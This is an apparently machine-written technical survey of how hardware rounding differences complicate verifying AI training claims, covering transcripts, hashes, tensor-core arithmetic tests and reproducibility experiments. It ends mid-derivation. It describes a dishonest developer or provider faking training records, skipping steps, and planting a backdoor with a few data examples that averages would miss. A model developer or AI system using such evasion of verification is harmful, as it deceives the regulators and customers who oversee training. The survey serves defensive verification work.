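# Hardware differences and the verification of claims about how AI models were trained

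## Claims about training, and why an honest re-run can give different numbers

AI companies make claims about how they trained their models, including how much computing they used, what data they trained on and what procedure they followed. Customers, regulators and rival governments may want to check those claims. The most direct check is recomputation, which means running all or part of the claimed training again and comparing the results. But different machines round numbers differently, so two honest runs of the same program can produce different results.

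Suppose a developer publishes a language model together with its training data, its code, and copies of the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) saved every hundred steps. A verifier loads one copy, runs the next hundred steps with the same data and code on a different kind of GPU, and compares the result with the developer's next copy. Almost all the weights differ slightly. The verifier then has to work out whether the developer lied about the training or the change of GPU caused the difference.

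A mismatch between the original training run and a re-run does not by itself show whether the developer's claim is false. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) repeated training on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, the same random seed and every deterministic setting switched on. The results still differed between GPU types, though every run was honest. A false statement about the data, an unrecorded setting or a broken chip would also produce a mismatch. What the verifier can conclude depends on which of these explanations they can rule out.

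### What a developer can claim

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a design for monitoring large training runs, lists properties that an inspector might want to establish. They include the total computing used in training, which tracks a model's capabilities, and the content of the data, such as whether it includes code for breaking into computers. They also include training settings, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the model's scores on agreed tests. Rules can combine these properties, for instance by capping the test scores of any model that received more than a set amount of one kind of training.

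Recomputation helps verify some of these claims more than others. To check an evaluation score, the verifier needs only the finished model and the test. The other claims are about how the model was trained. Rerunning a segment of training shows how much arithmetic that segment takes, but the verifier can calculate the total only if the developer disclosed every segment.

The developer also needs to make a claim about the initial weights, because false ones can make everything after them look valid. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the crudest trick, in which the developer declares that the final weights were the initial weights, so that there is no training left to explain. Shavit describes a subtler version, in which the developer splits one long run into several short ones and presents the final weights of each as the fresh initial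 weights of the next. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to begin from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that anyone can regenerate them.

A client who pays a cloud provider to adapt a model has the same problem as a government, on a smaller scale. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what a dishonest provider could do: skip steps, shrink the batches, substitute a cheaper base model, change the learning rate, add undisclosed data, or rewrite the records afterwards. Several of these save the provider money and still produce a plausible-looking model.

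### The parties and the record

The prover makes the claim, and the verifier checks it. Much of this literature assumes a prover who will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. Rounding matters a great deal in this case because the prover can blame any discrepancy on differences in how its chips round.

The prover hands over a training transcript, which Choi and colleagues write as T = {D, M, W}. D is the data in the order it was used, M holds the settings needed to repeat the run, including random seeds, and W is a series of checkpoints. Besides the weights, Xia and colleagues store the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random-number generator, and the current positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data in each checkpoint. A replay that lacks any of these can diverge from the original run even if it starts from the right weights.

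To stop the prover from editing the transcript later, the verifier asks the prover to commit to it by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that fixes its contents without revealing them. Srivastava and colleagues arrange the hashes of successive checkpoints in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes of hashes. If two parties end with different results, they can search the tree by repeated halving until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. But two checkpoints that differ in a single bit have unrelated hashes, so the search will also find a disagreement between honest parties whose chips round differently. A valid hash shows only that the file is the one the prover committed to, not that anybody did the training.

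The verifier normally repeats only segments of the training run, because repeating all of it takes as much computing as the original. Choi and colleagues observe that a government that routinely repeated whole training runs would need as much computing for audits as all AI developers together use for training.

### One training step

A training step starts with the forward pass, in which the model turns a batch of text into predictions, mostly by multiplying matrices. A loss function combines the errors in those predictions into a single number. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which gives how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. Finally, an optimizer moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step starts from the new weights.

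Training involves long sums throughout. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, often of thousands of terms. Normalization layers, which keep values to a steady scale, sum over a layer's values, and the loss sums over the words in the batch. The gradient involves the longest sums. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which each batch of the main phase held about 4.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) spread over 48 GPUs. The gradients were summed first on each GPU, then among the eight GPUs in each machine, and then among the six machines. If the last digit of any of these sums differs, the difference passes into the weights and then into every later step, and it can grow.

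### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is a number in scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. In a base-ten example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but a machine that keeps only three digits rounds it to 1250. Computers do the same in binary. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest hold the mantissa, which carries the digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give greater precision. The layouts below come from *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) and *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022). The last column follows from the number of mantissa bits.

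| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.00098 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |

The recommended FP8 variant is E4M3 for weights and the values passed between layers, and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range.

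The gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers get larger, which is why the order of addition matters. Badash and colleagues give a small example in FP16, with a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1. If we add from the left, a + b is exactly 0, and adding c gives 1. If we start with b + c instead, the exact value is −65503, which FP16 cannot represent. For magnitudes between 32,768 and 65,536, the exponent fixes the scale at 2¹⁵, and ten mantissa bits divide that range into steps of 2¹⁵ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 32. The nearest representable values are therefore −65504 and −65472. The exact value is 1 away from the first and 31 away from the second, so it rounds to −65504, and adding a then gives 0.

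So (a + b) + c = 1 and a + (b + c) = 0, and the hardware made no mistake in either case. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic specifies the result of each single addition, but not the order in which additions are done.

Most discrepancies are far smaller than this one. Thinking Machines added eight numbers (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives), whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. These differences don't matter to someone using the sum, but each answer would have a different hash.

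The name of a number format does not fully specify the arithmetic either. When a program stores 1000 in E4M3, whose maximum is 448, some software records 448 and other software records "not a number". The specification permits both, according to *Golden Ruler* (2026). Recent NVIDIA GPUs typically compute nominally FP32 matrix products in TF32, a coarser format that keeps only ten mantissa bits of each input, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). A transcript that records only "FP32" does not show which of the two formats was used.

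### Where the differences come from

Some differences have little to do with rounding. Training uses random numbers for the initial weights and the order of the data, among other things, and the same seed does not always produce the same numbers. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. Ordinary data-loading software also changes the order of the batches when the number of machines changes. Two runs that differ in either way diverge immediately. In principle, developers can fix this fairly simply by computing each random value directly from the seed and a position number, so that it doesn't depend on the machine, and by defining the order of the data once for all machine layouts.

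Software is the first source of rounding differences. Each operation on an accelerator (a chip built for neural-network arithmetic, such as a GPU) runs as a small program called a kernel, which sets the order in which a long list of numbers is added up (the reduction order). Libraries choose among many kernels according to the shape of the matrices and the model of GPU. Work is divided differently on a GPU with more compute units, so the partial sums differ. Compilers may also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice.

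In most kernels, the order of additions, once chosen, stays the same from run to run. It can change when a kernel uses atomic addition, because parallel threads add to one memory location in whatever order they arrive. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) traced all the true run-to-run variation found when trained models answer prompts to atomic additions in a few kernels. Those tests did not cover training, but atomic additions are more likely in backward passes, and Cankaya found them in the backward code of FlashAttention-3, a kernel for one of the main operations in language models.

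Chip designers fix some of the arithmetic in hardware, where no software setting can change it. An NVIDIA GPU multiplies small matrices in units called tensor cores, which add groups of products in a built-in order and cut off low-order bits in a way that varies between generations. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that, according to the documentation for cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels, no routine guarantees bitwise reproducibility across architectures.

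A defective chip may also return a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes periodically comparing hashes of model copies that should be identical during training, mainly to catch such chips. One faulty machine had already been used in earlier runs and caused only subtle symptoms. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that a system at ByteDance that replays the exact training workload handled 40 incidents in production. These faults complicate verification because an honest prover's record can contain a step that no working chip will reproduce.

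### Deterministic and invariant

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time under fixed conditions. It is invariant to a condition if it gives the same bits even when that condition changes. Thinking Machines ran one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits each time, so the kernel was deterministic. Another test showed that it was not invariant to batch size. The first row of a matrix was multiplied alone and then together with 2,047 other rows, and the results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, even though the other rows are mathematically irrelevant to it. The test was admittedly harsh, with single products as large as a million.

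Cankaya found the same pattern in whole models. Separate A100 GPUs at two cloud companies produced identical bits, so the individual card made no difference. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

The "deterministic mode" of a machine-learning framework lets a developer reproduce a run on the same machines, but it does not guarantee that a verifier with different machines will get the same results. The verifier can recreate the prover's conditions, which requires a record of the chip model, software versions, batch sizes and the division of work between chips. Alternatively, the prover can train with kernels that are invariant to those conditions. However, as Cankaya notes, if batch size does not affect the outputs, a verifier cannot use them to detect a false statement about batch size.

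Training can be reproduced bit for bit under some conditions, though in common practice it usually isn't. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that training is inherently non-reproducible, so a hash mismatch proves nothing. This is about right for common practice but too strong as a general rule. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic and batch-invariant from end to end. Donaghy and colleagues built training software in which one step gives the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. Under such conditions, a mismatch indicates a false record, a mistake in the set-up, or a fault.

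### Three grades of agreement

Bitwise reproducibility means that two runs produce exactly the same bits. If a replayed segment matches bit for bit, the verifier learns that the stated data and settings, applied to the stated starting checkpoint, produce the stated next checkpoint. A false claim would pass only if the false inputs led to exactly the same weights as the real ones. Shavit thinks it plausible that such inputs would be very hard to find, but nobody has proved this, and a prover who can invent the initial weights or the data has a better chance. The match covers only the steps that the verifier replayed. Xia and colleagues point out that if a provider tampers with one step and computes the rest correctly, every later step will replay perfectly from the altered weights.

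Agreement within a tolerance means that the two results differ by less than a set limit. Choi and colleagues measure the gap against the distance that training moved the weights. Let W₀ be the checkpoint at the start of a segment, W₁ the prover's checkpoint at its end, and Ŵ₁ the verifier's result. The segment passes if, with high probability,

$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_1 - W_1\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_1 - W_0\| + \|W_1 - W_0\|\right)} < \epsilon$$

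where the bars denote ordinary distance, taken over all the weights at once. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1 percent. A pass tells the verifier that the claimed segment leads close to the claimed result. It does not exclude a deliberate change smaller than ε, and ε cannot be smaller than the honest disagreement between the two parties' chips. Badash and colleagues object that nobody has shown such limits to hold against an adversary who shapes the change to fit inside them.

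Statistical reproducibility requires only that two runs be indistinguishable by a stated test, such as a comparison of benchmark scores over several runs. A match supports the claim that the stated procedure yields models of this kind, but does not show that it produced these particular weights. The usual summary figures are also imprecise. While debugging large training runs, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (*OpGuard*) found loss curves and gradient sizes too noisy to show why two runs had diverged, so they compared bits instead. Statistical reproducibility may be enough to verify a claim about an evaluation score. Claims about data are harder to verify, because a few added examples can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers) and would probably not change average benchmark scores.

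## Bench tests of how accelerators add and round

A verifier who wants an exact match but does not own the prover's chips can try emulation, which means reproducing in software every rounding step those chips would make. This requires knowing exactly how the chips add. Manufacturers do not publish this in enough detail, so researchers have worked it out by testing the chips. They run a single instruction on chosen numbers and infer the order of addition and the rounding rule from the bits of the result.

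The approach goes back to Paranoia, a program from the 1980s that checked whether computers followed the IEEE 754 standard. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (Fasi, Higham and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to three early generations of NVIDIA's matrix units. More recent work has produced software models that match the chips bit for bit.

### What manufacturers publish

NVIDIA's guide *Floating Point on NVIDIA GPU* covers the IEEE 754 standard, the fused multiply-add instruction and the compiler options that change results. NVIDIA's documentation of tensor cores is much vaguer. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) quotes its wording for sums with an FP32 output, which specifies "at least a single precision". A chip can meet that requirement in many ways that give different bits.

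Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *MMA-Sim* that no public document specifies the exact arithmetic that GPUs use for floating-point matrix multiplication. *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (2023) lists commercial hardware that adds many numbers at once and notes that most of its manufacturers give no low-level numerical details.

Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) point out in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that the Open Compute Project, an industry body, has standardised low-precision number formats but not the arithmetic that chips perform on them. They suggest that designers are departing from the IEEE 754 arithmetic standard to save circuitry. The standard would require the chip to round after every addition, and neural networks tolerate some error.

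### Testing a single instruction

A tensor core instruction multiplies two small matrices and adds a third. Each entry of the result has the form

$$d = c + a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_{16}b_{16}$$

where c is usually the running total from the previous instruction. Xie and colleagues gave every entry of the output the same inputs and got identical bits in all of them. It is therefore enough to study one such sum.

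The Hawkeye system of Badash and colleagues does this for three generations of NVIDIA GPUs: Ampere (which includes the A100), Ada Lovelace (the L40S) and Hopper (the H100). They first checked whether the chip rounds the individual products. In FP16 on Ampere, 2047 × 2047 gave exactly 4,190,209, which is far above the largest value FP16 can represent. The products are exact, so all the rounding happens in the addition.

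To find the order of addition, they used large numbers that cancel. Suppose some terms are 2²⁰ or −2²⁰ and the rest are 2⁻²⁰. A small term is lost if the chip adds it together with the large ones, because it is below the last digit that the adder keeps, but it remains in the sum if the chip adds it after the large terms have cancelled.

Badash and colleagues filled a chosen subset of the terms with large values that sum to zero, then repeated the sum with zeros in their place. If both runs give the same bits, the large values must have cancelled before they met any term outside the subset, so the chip adds that subset by itself first. They searched all possible subsets. On Ampere, the only subset of more than one term that passed was c together with the first eight products. The chip adds those nine terms, then adds their total to the remaining eight products. On Hopper, it adds c and all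 sixteen products at once.

Xie and colleagues use a variant in which one product is a huge number X, another is −X, and every other term is the same tiny number y. Dividing the output by y gives the number of terms that the chip added after X and −X cancelled. If X and −X are both among the first eight products, an A100 should return 8y, because it adds the last eight products after the cancellation. An H100 should return 0 wherever X and −X are placed.

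The next test measures how many bits the adder keeps. The inputs produce 1 − 1 + 2⁻ⁿ, and n increases until the last term vanishes. The smallest term that survives is 2⁻²⁴ on Ampere and 2⁻²⁵ on Hopper. The last place of an FP32 number just above 1 is worth 2⁻²³, so the Ampere adder keeps one more bit than FP32. Khattak and Mikaitis count it the same way, but Badash and colleagues describe the Ampere figure as consistent with FP32.

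Four further inputs show that Ampere drops the bits that do not fit. A last term of 2⁻²⁵ gave 0, and so did −2⁻²⁵, which rules out rounding towards minus infinity. A term of 1.5 × 2⁻²⁴ gave 2⁻²⁴, and 0.75 × 2⁻²⁴ gave 0. Rounding to the nearest value, with ties going to the even one, would have given 2⁻²³ and 2⁻²⁴ for the last two terms.

Normalisation means rewriting a number so that exactly one digit is before the point. The product 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25, or 10.01 in binary, which normalises to 1.001 × 2¹. Normalising the product before adding it would raise its exponent by one, and the smallest terms in the sum would lose one bit. Badash and colleagues computed 2.25 − 2.25 + 2⁻²⁴ from such products, and the 2⁻²⁴ remained in the result, so the chip does not normalise products before it adds them.

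Subnormal numbers are so close to zero that the format has no smaller exponent for them and stores them with leading zeros. Multiplying one by a large number can give a product of ordinary size. The tests indicate that the tensor core leaves the leading zeros in place, so the adder treats the product as having a larger exponent than it needs. Other small terms in the same sum are then more likely to be lost.

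The last test checks how the chip converts the total to FP32. Near 2.25 × 2²⁴, FP32 values are 4 apart. Adding 3 to that number would give the next value up if the chip rounded to nearest, but the result did not change, so the chip drops the extra bits here too.

### One small sum on two generations

For 16-bit inputs and FP32 output, the tests imply the following procedure for each group of products:

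1. Multiply each pair exactly.
2. Find the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
3. Line up every term with that exponent and drop all bits beyond a fixed number of places.
4. Add what is left, exactly.
5. Cut the total to FP32 and pass it to the next group as the running total.

The sum depends on which terms share a group and how many places the chip keeps. The order of terms within a group does not affect it, because the chip shortens each term separately and then adds them without further rounding.

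If the first three products in a sum are 1, −1 and 2⁻²⁵ and every other term is zero, the exact answer is 2⁻²⁵. The largest exponent is 0, so an A100 keeps 24 places after the binary point, drops the third product and returns 0. An H100 keeps 25 places and returns 2⁻²⁵.

If the third product is instead zero and the ninth is 2⁻²⁸, the A100 adds the first eight products and gets 0. The second group contains nothing large, so the A100 then returns the correct 2⁻²⁸. The H100 adds all sixteen products together and lines them up with the 1. It drops the ninth, which falls three places beyond the 25 that it keeps, and returns 0. The newer chip therefore keeps more places but is not always more accurate, so a verifier cannot correct for the change of generation by allowing for an error in one direction.

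The same procedure exposes a mistake in the example that opens the Hawkeye paper, which probably names the wrong chip. Badash and colleagues report that an FP16 sum with products of 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001 gives 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, but they later find that these two chips share a structure. The largest exponent is 15, so both chips keep bits down to 2¹⁵⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Each 0.001 is smaller than that, so both chips should return 0. An H100 keeps one more place, down to about 0.00098. It would truncate each 0.001 to that value and return about 0.00195, which rounds to the reported 0.0020.

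### Checking the models against random inputs

Targeted tests can find only the features that somebody thought to test for. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore use targeted tests to build a model of a chip, compare it with the chip on millions of random inputs, examine any mismatches, and correct the model until none remain. They did this for eleven NVIDIA GPUs released between 2017 and 2024.

Their results show that a nearly complete model can still get many sums wrong. They began with the targeted tests of *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025), which had correctly found the group sizes and the number of places kept. On FP16 inputs between −128 and 128, the resulting model still disagreed with the V100 on 22.5 percent of sums, with the A100 on 15.5 percent and with the H100 on 13 percent. The model had not accounted for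 the hardware's lack of normalisation. On a V100, a sum that contains 2.25 can differ depending on whether the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 or 1 × 2.25.

The model also lacked a rule for extremely small BF16 values, for which the chip does not let the largest exponent fall below a fixed floor. Khattak and Mikaitis learned of this when a user reported a mismatch on GitHub. Without the rule, the model failed on only 0.006 percent of sums in one set of A100 tests and on none in another. After adding it, they found no mismatches, including in a run of 100 million BF16 inputs on three of the generations. Badash and colleagues report the same floors, −132 for Ampere and −133 for Hopper, and the two teams also agree on the group sizes and the number of places. This agreement is better evidence than either team's match rate alone.

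The introduction to the Hawkeye paper gives a success rate of 100 percent on 4096 × 4096 matrices, but the results section reports exact matches for 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices and uses the 4096 × 4096 case only to measure speed. Emulating a multiplication of that larger size took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, depending on the format and the GPU being emulated. An A100 at its advertised peak speed would need less than half a millisecond. Badash and colleagues have not yet optimised the code, and they argue that a verifier can tolerate slow emulation because it has to reproduce a computation only once. But at this speed, a verifier could emulate only small samples of a large training run.

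### AMD's matrix units

Xie and colleagues modelled ten GPU architectures, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD, and needed nine algorithms to cover all the GPUs' matrix instructions. Each algorithm matched the hardware on more than a million sets of random matrices per instruction. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) then studied three AMD generations in more detail and found three different designs.

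The table below gives the arithmetic for FP16 inputs and FP32 output. The NVIDIA rows come from Khattak and Mikaitis, and the AMD rows from Khattak and colleagues. "Places kept" is the number of binary places kept below the largest exponent in the group.

| Chip | Products added together | Places kept | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | drops extra bits |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | drops extra bits |
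| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | drops extra bits |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | all | to nearest |
| AMD MI210, MI250 | 2 at a time, in groups of 4 | rounds to FP32 after each addition | to nearest |
| AMD MI300 | 8 | 24 | to nearest |

The MI300 looks like an A100 with better final rounding, but it adds the running total after the products rather than with them. When it lines up the two, it rounds towards minus infinity, so reversing the sign of every input can change the output's magnitude as well as its sign. For example, 1 plus a running total slightly above 2⁻²⁴ gives 1, but reversing both signs gives −(1 + 2⁻²³).

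The MI300 model needed four rounds of correction. After the second, Khattak and colleagues found no mismatches in a million or more tests of each format. They then found one mismatch in a slightly larger run of 1.25 million FP16 tests. The final version passed 10 million tests in each 16-bit format and in TF32, and 20 million in FP8.

They also calculate how much a clean run proves. If N random tests produce no mismatch, then with certainty 1 − ε the true mismatch rate for inputs of that kind is below about

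$$\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{N}$$

For 10 million tests and ε of one in a million, the limit is about 1.4 mismatches per million sums. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices involves about 4.3 billion sums of sixteen products, so a model at that limit could still make about 5,900 errors in a single multiplication. The actual number may well be zero. Khattak and Mikaitis argue, for their NVIDIA models, that dropping the extra bits leaves few special cases for a random test to miss. But random tests alone cannot show that the number is zero, and their inputs are not distributed like the numbers in a real training run. Before using a model to accuse a prover, a verifier should run any disputed sum on the real chip.

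### When the number format does not determine the arithmetic

The differences between generations are much larger in FP8. The FP8 units of the H100 and L40S keep only 13 places, while those of the B200 keep 25. A simpler test, from PyTorch's *Some Matrix Multiplication Engines Are Not As Accurate As We Thought*, gives the same figure for the H100. The test sets the lowest bits of each FP32 output to zero. Zeroing up to ten bits changed nothing, so those bits must have been zero already, which leaves 13 of the 23 mantissa bits.

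The same chip can also perform FP8 multiplication in more than one way. PyTorch reports that changing one tuning setting made the compiler convert the FP8 inputs to FP16 and send them to the FP16 units, which keep almost the full precision of FP32. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one of the H100's FP8 instructions always does this. That instruction also splits the products between two separate sums in alternating pairs, which none of the chip's other modes do. A transcript entry that says only "FP8 on an H100" is therefore incomplete, just as one that says only "FP32" is. The verifier needs the compiled kernel, or enough information about the software to rebuild it.

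### Other accelerators

These bit-exact models all describe NVIDIA or AMD GPUs. None of the teams tested a Google TPU, an Amazon Trainium or a Huawei Ascend, although developers train large AI models on all three.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) describes the arithmetic of Google's first TPU, which multiplied 8-bit integers and added the products in 32-bit accumulators. Integer addition gives the same total in any order unless it overflows, so that chip would have been easy to emulate. But it only ran models that had already been trained, and the later TPUs that Google uses for training work in floating point.

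*A RISC-V Simulator for the Tenstorrent Tensix Architecture* (2026) ran identical programs on a simulator and on a real card from Tenstorrent, a smaller maker of AI chips. It reports that the two gave similarly accurate results, which is a weaker finding than a bitwise match.

Badash and colleagues expect their tests to work on other manufacturers' chips, and they may well be right. But the results for one chip will not carry over to another, as designs can change even within one manufacturer's line. AMD changed its design in each of three successive generations. For a chip that the published models don't cover, a verifier would need a specification from the manufacturer or physical access to a sample.

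### From one instruction to a training run

Testers can check some parts of a chip on every possible input. Accelerators compute functions such as exponentials and square roots in special units, whose results can differ slightly from the correctly rounded ones. Each function takes a single 32-bit input, so there are only about 4.3 billion cases, and Cankaya recorded the chip's outputs for all of them. Khattak and Mikaitis count about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs for a matrix instruction that takes sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers, which is too many to test.

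The kernel sets the order of addition across instructions. A sum of 4096 products takes 256 instructions of sixteen products each. Khattak and Mikaitis's software chains these in sequence and is not designed to match NVIDIA's matrix routines. Badash and colleagues leave attention, convolutions and the emulation of a complete model to future work. Cankaya has since combined such chip models with kernel models to emulate a complete language model answering prompts, but not the backward pass.

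Training also involves the backward pass, the optimizer and the summing of gradients across many GPUs. An emulator can in principle reproduce all of these if the order of every addition is fixed and the prover records it. If a kernel uses atomic additions, knowing the tensor core's arithmetic does not help the verifier recover their order.

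## Experiments that repeat training with other hardware, kernels or seeds

Bench tests show that two chips can compute the same sum and get results that differ in the last bits, but they don't show how this difference affects a model after thousands of training steps. To find out, researchers train the same model many times and change only one thing between runs, such as the random seed, the kernels or the points at which the software rounds. The most repeated experiments used small image classifiers, which need so little compute that researchers can train them a hundred times.

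### Changing one bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier, on two NVIDIA V100 GPUs. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They studied four sources of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the data, the random cropping and flipping of pictures, and the nondeterministic kernels in cuDNN. For each source, they trained 100 models with the other sources held fixed.

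The results were almost the same whichever source of randomness was varied. Accuracy was about 90 percent throughout, with a standard deviation between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points. Two models from the same group disagreed on 10.5 to 10.7 percent of the test pictures. In one test, cuDNN's nondeterminism changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003 percent, but over a full training run it made models differ as much as if they had started from unrelated weights.

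They then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They switched to deterministic kernels, picked one weight in the first layer and moved it to the next value that FP32 can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after the first epoch (one pass through the data) and by 10.42 points after the third. After 500 epochs, the two models scored 90.0 and 90.12 percent. Across 100 runs, each with a different changed weight, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points and pairs of models disagreed on 10.6 percent of pictures.

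The result held for a small recurrent language model, where a one-bit change led to disagreement on 17.7 percent of predictions. It was weaker on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where runs with a one-bit change disagreed on 0.30 percent of predictions, compared with 0.56 percent when everything varied. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) replicated the experiment with short training runs and found 7.0 to 7.5 percent disagreement after a slight change to one initial weight.

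In linear models, by contrast, a one-bit change altered no test predictions, and the two runs stayed close together throughout. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back. The instability therefore comes from how deep networks respond to training, and rounding only introduces the initial difference.

### Randomness from the tools

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues separated the randomness that developers introduce on purpose (initial weights, data order, cropping) from the variation that hardware and software add. They trained image classifiers on three types of NVIDIA GPU and on Google's TPUv2, usually ten times per setting, but five times for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

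| Model and data | What varied | Runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Predictions that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | initial weights | 100 | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | cuDNN kernels | 100 | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | one bit of one weight | 100 | 0.21 | 10.6% |
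| ResNet-18, ImageNet (Summers and Dinneen) | one bit of one weight | 20 | 0.09 | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (Zhuang and colleagues) | deliberate random choices | 5 | 0.10 | 14.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (Zhuang and colleagues) | hardware and software | 5 | 0.05 | 14.7% |

The TPU is deterministic by design, so it added no variation of its own, but its results depended on the order of the data. Zhuang and colleagues put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into a single batch, so shuffling them should have made no mathematical difference. The trained models still disagreed on some predictions, because shuffling changed the order in which the chip added up the gradients.

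These experiments measure the spread among runs on one kind of chip, so they do not compare a model trained on a GPU with one trained on a TPU. Srivastava and colleagues compared types of NVIDIA GPU directly and found similar accuracy but very different predictions.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility*, isolated the effect of a single nondeterministic kernel, PyTorch's index_add, which adds values into chosen positions of an array. They trained a two-layer graph neural network 1,000 times to classify 2,708 scientific papers using the 5,429 citations between them. After ten epochs on a GPU, all 1,000 models had different weights but similar losses. When the models then made predictions with deterministic kernels, their outputs differed by about four parts per million on average. This is much smaller than the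 disagreements in the table, probably because ten epochs gave the differences little time to grow.

They also tested plain sums, which matter in scientific computing. Adding a million double-precision numbers in a different order changed the total by up to about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Some of the tests for CP2K, a quantum-chemistry program, have tolerances as low as 10⁻¹⁴, so reordering alone could make them fail. When they computed a sum entirely with atomic additions, the errors were not normally distributed, so a verifier who assumes they are could set the wrong tolerance.

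### The cost of deterministic settings

A developer can remove run-to-run variation on one type of GPU by using deterministic settings, but how much this slows training depends heavily on the operation and the chip. Zhuang and colleagues measured GPU time for ten common image networks. On a V100, deterministic settings raised it to 1.01 times normal for MobileNet and 1.85 times for VGG-19. The largest slowdown was in a six-layer test network with large filters, which took 7.46 times as long on a P100, 2.41 times on a V100 and 1.96 times on a T4. (The paper's abstract gives the first figure as an overhead of 746 percent, but normal time is 100 percent in its chart, so the overhead is 646 percent.) Training slows because deterministic mode restricts the software to a narrow range of kernels.

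All these GPUs date from 2018 or earlier, and determinism slowed the newer ones less. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that a well-written sum in a fixed order was 0.2 percent slower than the fastest nondeterministic one on a V100 and 4.5 percent slower on a GH200. On AMD's MI250X, the fastest version was deterministic. They conclude that programmers have no reason to use atomic additions for an ordinary parallel sum. The slowdown was much larger for PyTorch's index_add, whose deterministic version took 161 microseconds on an H100, against 13 for the default. They also got an error when they requested a deterministic version of another operation, although the documentation listed one.

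### How a small difference grows

A simple model shows how one bit can matter so much. In plain gradient descent, each step moves a weight by the learning rate η times the slope of the loss. Suppose two runs differ by a small amount e in some direction, and the loss has curvature h in that direction. Their slopes then differ by about he, and after the step the runs differ by about

$$e' \approx (1-\eta h)\,e$$

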